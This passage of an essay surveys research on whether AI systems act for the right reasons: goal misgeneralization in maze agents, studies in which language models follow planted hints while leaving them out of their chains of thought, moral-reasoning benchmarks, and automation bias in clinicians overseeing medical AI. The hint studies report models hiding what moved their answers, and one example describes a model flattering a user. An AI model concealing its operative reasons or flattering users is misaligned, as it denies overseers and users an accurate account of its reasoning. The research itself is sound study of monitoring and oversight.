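The difference between a goal and a habit matters more for predicting what else the agent will do. If the only way forward led back to the left for a while, an agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end would take it, while an agent with a habit of pressing "right" would stay where it was. Langosco and colleagues consider capable pursuit of the wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

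### Training on rare conflict cases

In CoinRun, randomly placed coins in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this share in three simpler games, played in mazes on a small grid. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in another. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that were conflict cases from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with no conflict cases and with only conflict cases.

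With ordinary training, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of the levels were conflict cases. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked for CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the agents were not simply failing at the new levels. Agents that did badly in the conflict cases went to the corner or the dish, and they still solved the ordinary levels.

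Rare conflict cases may have little effect on training because failing them barely lowers an agent's average score. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 point and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, and a perfect agent averages 1. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce either agent.

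Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training that reduces an agent's *regret* instead:

regret = best achievable reward in a level − the agent's reward in that level

The corner-seeking agent has no regret in the ordinary levels and a regret of 1 in a level where the cheese is outside the corner. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. The adversary would give this agent only levels with the cheese outside the corner until it learned to go to the cheese.

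The researchers prove that an idealized version of this works. If an agent's worst regret is within a small amount ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best achievable on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The basic proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Designers must also be able to train on conflict cases and reward the right thing in them, and a hospital can't do either if every pneumonia patient it has seen had the marker.

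Real training only approximates the ideal. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored levels. In the corner game, every version of these methods succeeded when 1% of the levels were conflict cases, a share at which ordinary training failed. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of conflict cases they tried.

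But calculating the exact regret requires solving each level with a separate algorithm, which is rarely possible outside such small games. A more realistic version uses the best reward so far in a level as an estimate of the best achievable. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. Agents rarely do well by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low there, and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered most.

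The methods also had trouble when the training levels included no conflict cases, since the adversary had none to select. ACCEL could overcome this if its changes included moving the cheese to a random place. The designers would have to allow changes that separate the cheese from the corner, but they would not need to know in advance that the agent would prefer the corner.

### Goals left over from earlier training

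Sometimes the training and reward don't settle which fact gives the agent its reason to act. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), following colour over shape. Like the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, this test has no right answer until someone specifies one. Langosco and colleagues count the choice as a failure only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

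Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in their maze agents, which relied more on shape than on colour. The two studies used different mazes and objects, so neither preference seems to be a fixed property of such agents.

Brown and Young were mainly interested in how an agent's earlier training affects its later choices. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to reach a second object, which made 108 agents in all. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 games per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

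The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then predicted that the agent would more often reach the higher-scoring object in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had learned to reach only one object at a time.

Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned much less about the new feature.

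Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the total is high enough. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that every feature's value starts at 0, that all features are equally easy to learn, and that training continues until the goal is worth 1.

| | Black | Cross | Ring |
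|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a black cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on a black ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, the black ring is already worth 0.5 because it is black. Training adds another 0.5, divided equally between "black" and "ring". At the end, the black ring is worth 1 but the black cross is worth 1.25. Given a choice between the two, the agent would more often go to the black cross, even though its designers had most recently rewarded it for reaching the ring.

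The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It predicted their choices better than a version based only on the last stage of training. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it could also predict the choices of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so in these mazes what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order of its training.

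The study used one type of network in one kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance. Still, a tester who chooses conflict cases based only on the most recent training could miss a correlate the agent acquired earlier. In the invented example, she would have to put a black cross in the maze to discover that the agent prefers it to the ring.

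## Comparing stated reasons with what moves the answer: language models

Unlike a pneumonia detector, a language model can produce a reason for almost anything it outputs. A tester can therefore compare the *stated reason*, which appears in the text, with the *operative reason*, which made a difference to the answer. But a plausible stated reason can also mislead the tester by making reliance on a correlate look like good judgment.

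People's explanations can mislead too. Arpaly reads Huckleberry Finn as having a better reason for helping Jim than he realised. But a language model's explanation can also be part of the process that produces its answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. The model generates each word from the text so far, so the answer can depend on the chain.

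*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a model's final answer depends on its chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains short or inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on the final answer varied considerably from task to task. Some chains are calculations that the answer depends on, while in other cases the model would have given the same answer anyway.

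### A hint in the question

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an influential comparison of stated and operative reasons. The basic procedure is simple:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
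4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The third step resembles adding a copyright notice to a picture of a car. The hint correlates with the correct answer because professors are often right, and the switch in answers is evidence that the hint moved the answer. The fourth step is new, because the horse classifier gave no reason that could be checked.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate below 20%, perhaps because many individual settings fell below that level. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When the rewards in further training increased the models' use of hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

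### What counts as mentioning the hint

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that included them.

Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three models judged the remaining chains. The table gives the percentage of chains that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

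| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

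For the same chains of thought, the models' disclosure of the professor's opinion looks nearly perfect by the phrase search and rather poor by the judge. A chain that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search but might not pass the judge. The phrase search may be enough for a supervisor who only wants a warning that a hint was present, but someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did needs the judge's stricter standard.

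The scoring method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the phrase search, with 98.9%, but seventh under the single judge, with 68.3%. The models also really differ, since the single judge applied the same instructions to all of them and their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained very little of this variation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the single judge, almost twice the 39% from Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, and one included an instruction to use the information. This may have made the models more likely to mention the hints, so the higher score doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had become more candid.

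Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers choose questions and judge awareness of the hint differently. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so that the model is less likely to guess the hinted answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) instructs its judge to count a remark that an answer "seems to be the expected answer" as awareness of the hint. A stricter judge could reasonably reject that remark because it leaves out where the expectation came from.

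Young also found phrases about the hint in roughly 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. These counts don't establish suppression, because a short final answer omits most of what is in the chain. But they suggest that a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

### Hints that take work to follow

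The newest follow-up, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), tests eleven models with two kinds of hint. A simple hint gives the answer away, while a complex one requires some calculation to use. The paper measures how often a model follows a hint without mentioning it, then subtracts how often the model gives the same answer with no hint, because models sometimes change their answers for unrelated reasons.

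All eleven models sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, but the highest rate was roughly ten times the lowest. With complex hints, the rates were low after the researchers subtracted the baseline, with the clear exception of Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points. The rates were probably low because a model often has to write out the calculation to follow a complex hint, which leaves evidence in its chain of thought.

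The result supports reading chains of thought to catch shortcuts that take several steps, but using a professor's opinion or a copyright notice takes no calculation. The researchers also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints only about half as often when they filtered the questions. They think some of the earlier hint-following came from questions the model couldn't solve by itself, where taking a hint is sensible.

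Planted hints can reveal only the influences a tester thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks instead for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and something other than the quantities probably led to both answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests models' explanations by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. It also reports chains of thought that contain no false reason but leave out something important to the decision. The hint experiment mostly detects such omissions and provides less evidence about whether the reasons in the chain had any influence.

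### Finding the morally relevant facts

On moral questions, a model has to get the reasons right as well as the answer. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a colleague needs the model to notice which details matter.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with people on this task. Each read short scenarios and listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified any missing information. Hundreds of other people then saw pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these five points. The researchers converted the choices into a score β for each respondent, with lay people at 0. The probability that assessors prefer respondent *i* to respondent *j* is then

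*P*(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The first experiment used 12 published scenarios. Four of the six models scored significantly higher than lay people at identifying relevant features, and none scored lower. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which means assessors would prefer its list to a lay person's about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. They also recruited professional philosophers. Three models now scored significantly below lay people at identifying relevant features, and the other three scored about the same as lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means assessors would prefer its list only about 41% of the time. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any point.

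The scoring favoured the human respondents in some ways. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario, but used each model's first answer. They also didn't control for differences in writing style. Still, they selected the human answers in the first experiment too, so that alone can't explain why the models did worse in the second.

It is less clear that irrelevant detail explains the result. The second experiment also used unfamiliar scenarios, left out the loaded words that might have pointed to the relevant facts, and had mostly British assessors instead of mostly North American ones. To isolate the effect of the detail, the researchers would need to present the same scenario with and without it.

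The scores also depend on assessors' preferences, because nobody has a complete list of morally relevant facts comparable to the six conditions for the fictional pension benefit. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of assessors agreed on the better response. With eight or nine people per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64%.

### Judgments that change after a bad smell

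Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, made the comparison more directly. They placed a short emotional story before a moral choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell, a neutral one getting ready for work, and a pleasant one a picnic. They measured how much probability the model gave to the action that follows a moral rule:

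share = *p*(follow the rule) / (*p*(follow the rule) + *p*(break the rule))

They report in their summary that such distractions can shift moral judgments by over 30%, even where the right choice is clear. This figure comes from comparing an unpleasant story with no story in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. For that model, pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the share, so adding a story of any kind caused much of the shift. The largest average effect of an unpleasant story compared with a neutral one was a little over 10 percentage points.

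Unpleasant stories produced the lowest share of rule-following choices in all four models tested. When the models judged other people's behaviour instead, the stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, but they raised the probability that Qwen3-4B would call an action wrong by over 15 points compared with a neutral story. All the models received the same stories and were scored the same way, so this difference comes from the models. Unpleasant pictures had much weaker effects, and the largest average shift from a neutral picture was 1.56 points.

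Telling a model to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two models. Letting the model reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The scenarios addressed the reader as "you", and in one chain of thought Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood after the unpleasant experience and act accordingly. If it was predicting what someone would do, the story was relevant to the question it was answering. Firestone warns that this kind of misunderstanding can make a test miss an ability.

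### Whether the list of features survives

In July 2026, several of the researchers behind the experiment with philosophers published a more optimistic study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot et al., 2026). It gave eight large models 1,000 scenarios and asked them to list the morally relevant features. It then repeated each request after adding one of Shaw's stories, an irrelevant detail or an unrelated conversation. A model that tracks what matters should list largely the same features each time.

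To compare the lists without another model as judge, the researchers turned each feature into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each feature in one list *A*, they found the most similar feature in the other list *B*, then averaged the results:

similarity = (1 / |*A*|) Σₐ max_b cos(*a*, *b*)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher when the features are closer in meaning. As a minimum standard, they used the average similarity between lists for unrelated scenarios, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 depending on the model. The average similarity between lists with and without added material was between 0.80 and 0.86. A much smaller model often scored near or below the minimum, so the measure can detect a large failure.

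The average similarity score could still miss the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists five features of a scenario. After someone adds a distracting story, four of them still have close matches, each scoring 0.9, but the fifth, that the patient refused treatment, is gone, and its closest match scores 0.6. The average is 0.84, well within the range the researchers report. The number of features changed significantly for most combinations of model and added material. Kilov and colleagues think this reflects how finely the models divided the same content, but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to show changes in the content itself.

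They present the result as contrary to Shaw's, but both could be correct. Shaw tested mostly small models and measured their choices, whereas the July study tested large models with extensive reasoning and measured only which features they listed. A model could list the same features before and after an unpleasant story and still change its verdict. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the July study is closer to a test of receptivity, while the choices Shaw measured also involve reactivity.

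### The case that models match experts

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a different explanation for the low scores on another test, MoReBench. This test pairs moral dilemmas with criteria that philosophers wrote for a good analysis. Leading models' answers typically satisfied about 60 to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar argue that this compares two different tasks, since the philosophers listed considerations while the models wrote essays. When three leading models wrote lists of criteria instead, the lists covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points.

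Zhu and Lazar also found that the wording of the criteria lowered the scores. Some criteria combined several demands or required a point in a very specific form. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of criteria that it judged too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

It is less clear whether the new scores are more accurate. More general criteria are easier to satisfy, and the model that rewrote them and the model that reviewed them were both among those tested. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so either the two are almost equally good at moral analysis or the revised test no longer measures the difference between them.

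The claim that models exceed experts rests partly on the additional points in their lists. Across 100 dilemmas, the models listed 2.26 times as many unique points (those missing from the other group's lists) as the philosophers did. But almost half of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to the models' 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' unique points may not be substantive moral considerations.

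Their list-writing test also included a version of Llama 3.2 3B, the small model behind Shaw's 30% figure. Its lists covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points. Evidently, a model can list the right considerations and still change its choices when someone adds an irrelevant story. Zhu and Lazar say their results leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### The facsimile problem

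In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The *facsimile problem* is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without moral competence. For example, it may reproduce an argument from a similar dilemma in its training data. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the stated reasons can be part of the imitation.

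Haas and colleagues propose paired tests, in which a model's answer should change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant facts do. Suppose a nurse asks whether to tell a patient's sister about a diagnosis. The answer should depend on whether the patient has consented, but not on whether the corridor smells of coffee. A model that recommends confidentiality in every case passes the test for irrelevant facts but fails the one for relevant facts. The July test covers only irrelevant facts, and Kilov and colleagues recognise that a model could pass it by producing the same generic list for every scenario.

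Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how context changes the moral judgments of 22 models. They used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, and varied each in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefits, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with family or friends. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the average shifts were similar in size, at 8.3 points for benefits, 10.5 for suffering and 12.2 for relationships. But on average the models reacted most strongly to benefits, while the people reacted most strongly to relationships.

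It's unclear whether a competent judge should react to all of these changes. Sauter and Schirmer kept the main outcomes fixed, so the versions about benefits and suffering mostly made existing facts more prominent. A model that had already taken those facts into account would have no reason to change its answer. Only the third version clearly introduces a new fact, and philosophers disagree about how far family ties justify breaking a rule. Agreement with people doesn't settle whether a model should react, because people may be wrong to react as they do.

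Paired tests therefore work best where the relevant facts are uncontroversial, such as the patient's consent. They also cover only the pairs someone has constructed. A sufficiently good imitation could pass them all, just as the brightness of the night could match the tides without the sea affecting it.

### Whether a machine can respond to reasons at all

Some philosophers think that no test of this kind could show that a machine responds to reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it decides as well as a person or better. On their view, acting for a reason requires mental states that machines lack, such as beliefs and desires, or the ability to take a fact as a reason. A weapon that always spared civilians would conform to moral reasons without acting for them, like Kant's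 shopkeeper. They conclude that its decisions would be morally deficient in that respect, whatever their results.

They also argue that a machine can't replicate human moral judgment by following a list of rules, because no list can capture it. This argument is weaker against language models, because nobody programs their moral judgments as a list of rules. The argument about mental states is not weakened, because it doesn't depend on how engineers build the machine.

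One possible reason to deny that machines have these mental states is that machines aren't conscious. Jen Semler argued in 2025 that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. If she is right, lacking experience doesn't by itself rule out responding to moral reasons. But her argument concerns what is possible in principle, and a particular machine might still lack the other capacities agency requires.

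Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further and credits current language models with some responsiveness to reasons. As a functionalist, she holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything inside a model that plays the role of a belief is a belief, whatever the model is made of. Purves and colleagues' argument therefore depends on whether beliefs and desires involve more than their causal roles, and a paired test could not settle that question.

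Sekatskaya's evidence is that developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, a model asked to assess a friend's mediocre novel has to find a compromise that no exact algorithm specifies. She argues that it can do this only by tracking human reasons, which she explains as what its users want. What users want often differs from the normative reasons that Veluwenkamp thinks a system should track. A model that praises the novel because its user hopes for praise is responding to the user's wishes, not to the quality of the book.

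She applies Fischer and Ravizza's standard of weak responsiveness, which is also low because one suitable alternative scenario is enough to meet it. A model can therefore be weakly responsive to reasons and still follow a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor.

If the sceptics are right, we can't literally say that a language model recognises a reason, acts on it or gives it as its own. *Receptivity* would then mean only that the network carries information about a fact, and *reactivity* that this information affects the output. We also couldn't praise the model for acting well or blame it for acting badly. Shaw and colleagues, who don't regard language models as moral agents, place responsibility on the people who design, deploy and use them.

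But tracking, as defined for the X-ray programs, doesn't depend on any of this. Like anyone else, a sceptic can use a model's outputs to test whether its advice to the nurse depends on the patient's consent. The sceptic can still treat the model's chain of thought like a heatmap, as a clue to what influenced the answer, and check it by changing the facts it mentions.

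## Checking whether a human supervisor makes up for the machine's failure

Even if a detector relies on a hospital's marker, the doctor may notice when the marker is misleading and overrule the detector, so that the two together still meet the tracking condition.

A tester can find out whether doctors notice the detector's mistakes by having them judge the conflict cases with its output in front of them. The tester then fills in the four-cell table with the doctors' final answers instead of the detector's. Other doctors have to judge the same cases without the detector, because people would make some of the mistakes anyway. Ordinary cases should outnumber conflict cases, as they do in practice, since a doctor who sees an error in every other case may soon stop trusting the tool.

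### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each patient.

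The clinicians judged two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

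The table adds each reported change to the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

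The heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little or not at all, but they fell far short of making up the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had tried to make the explanations obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the biased predictions.

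Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. These cases belong in the cell of the four-cell table where the correlate is present and the fact is absent. The clinicians had each patient's history and laboratory results, which the heatmaps did not cover, but many still followed the model.

An online survey differs from work on a ward, and the participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34. Radiologists might also have understood the heatmaps better, but specialists do not always benefit from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

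### Physicians trained to question the advice

Hospitals now also have language models, which give advice in words, and a common proposal is to train doctors to evaluate that advice critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

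Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages appear to include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably larger.

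Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinicians using AI, that everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT-4o, so it shows that errors in the advice lowered trained physicians' scores, but not that faulty advice was worse than no advice.

Seeing the model's reasoning may not help a supervisor much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer did no better after they also saw the model's chain of thought, although the estimates are very imprecise.

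A detector can also mislead its supervisor by failing to flag a disease. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers, who typically found 71% of a set of cancers unaided but only 39% when using an AI system that had missed them. A detector that relies on chest drains would make the same mistake more likely, because it tends to miss collapsed lungs that nobody has treated. The study was small and included far more AI errors than readers would normally see, so it does not establish how often readers miss cancers this way in practice.

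The problem may also arise with advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### How many conflict cases a supervisor must catch

An invented example shows what a supervisor has to achieve. At a new hospital, a detector is right about 700 of 1,000 patients and wrong about the other 300, all of them conflict cases. A doctor working alone would be right about 800. With the detector, she either accepts its yes-or-no answer or reverses it, which corrects the answer if it was wrong but creates a new mistake if it was right.

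| Correct advice she wrongly overrules | Correct answers kept, out of 700 | Conflict cases she must catch to match 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| 5% | 665 | 135 of 300 (45%) |
| 10% | 630 | 170 of 300 (57%) |
| 20% | 560 | 240 of 300 (80%) |

To do better than she would alone, she must catch more than the number in the last column. In general, the pair beats the unaided doctor when

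(1 − *c*)(1 − *w*) + *ck* > *u*

where *c* is the share of conflict cases, *w* the share of correct advice she overrules, *k* the share of conflict cases she catches, and *u* her accuracy alone.

Doubting all of the detector's answers equally does not help. If she reversed a fifth of its answers at random, she would be right about 620 patients, fewer than the detector alone. She has to doubt it more when it is wrong than when it is right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a report on a later trial with 72 physicians, calls this "trust calibration".

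At the hospital where the detector was trained, perhaps only 50 of 1,000 patients are conflict cases. Even if the doctor missed all 50 and wrongly overruled 5% of the correct advice, the pair would be right about roughly 900 patients. Working alone, she would be right about 40 of the 50 conflict cases, assuming she is equally accurate on every kind of patient. The pair makes fewer mistakes overall than she does alone, but it tracks the disease less well in the patients for whom the correlate is misleading.

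### Whether oversight is only symbolic

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, argues that human oversight of AI in health care is more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Its reasons include that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning a system's output, and that AI can amplify existing inequities on an enormous scale. It also argues that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

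Their article presents an argument without measurements. The trials with faulty advice support its conclusion, but they support its explanation less well. Jabbour's participants followed biased models in an online survey, with no patients waiting, so the pressures of hospital work cannot fully explain why people follow faulty advice.

The best evidence for pairing a person with a machine comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 Swedish women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readings. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

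This shows that a pair can do better than people alone. But these figures do not separate out the cases where the AI was wrong. The pair could have done better by finding cancers that people alone miss, even if the readers caught few of the AI's errors.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a particular spot on an image, because the reader can check it by looking there. Checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This might explain why, in one trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test that explanation.

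The machine can also hand over the cases it is uncertain about. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that, for a severe lung condition, a model that read chest X-rays first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians would do better than either alone. This can catch a shortcut's errors only if the model becomes less certain when the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

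There is a reasonable case for oversight when the supervisor has evidence about the patient that does not come from the detector, and has time to use it. She should form an opinion before seeing the detector's answer, and she must be free to disagree with it. Somebody also has to measure how often she catches the detector's errors and how often she wrongly overrules it.

### Whose reasons the pair follows

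Supervisors are not always free to disagree. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) discusses NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. Its developers have not fully disclosed what goes into the score, but one reported factor is how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. A patient may travel far to seek drugs, or simply because they live in the countryside.

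A doctor could correct the score by asking the patient why she travelled so far. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to someone with a high score risks legal liability and even losing her licence, so she has a strong incentive to follow the score whatever the patient says. In one reported case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis who had a high score, and it later emerged that her pet's medication had counted towards the score.

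*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) offers a way to describe whose reasons prevail in such a system. It places reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. A driver's intention to brake is a near ("proximal") reason. Her plan to get home safely is a more distant ("distal") one. Laws and social norms are more distant still, and usually express the reasons of legislators or society.

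Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016 between a Tesla on autopilot and a lorry crossing its path. The car followed the driver's near reasons. It drove itself because he had let go of the controls, and it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not follow his more distant intention to arrive safely, because it could not detect the lorry and was not designed to slow down and stop when he failed to respond to its warnings. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control.

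Hospital software that files whatever the doctor clicks is like that car. It carries out her intention to accept the detector's answer and move on to the next patient, even when this conflicts with her aim of treating the people who have pneumonia. Software designed to serve that aim might hide the detector's answer until she had recorded her own.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule under which a system follows a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a man tries to drive past the scene of an accident, and his car pulls over so that he has to help. The rule may be dangerous in a case like NarxCare, where the authorities' aim of reducing opioid prescriptions is more distant than a doctor's intention to relieve one patient's pain, and so would come first. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration and accept that people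 can reasonably disagree about which reasons should prevail.

### Who could have run the test

If a detector relies on a correlate and a patient is harmed, the detector's failure does not determine who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone can be "in the loop" without being in control, for example if their job is just to press a button when a light goes on. Some kinds of legal liability require only a causal contribution, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, capacity and opportunity. It therefore matters who could have tested the detector with conflict cases, and when.

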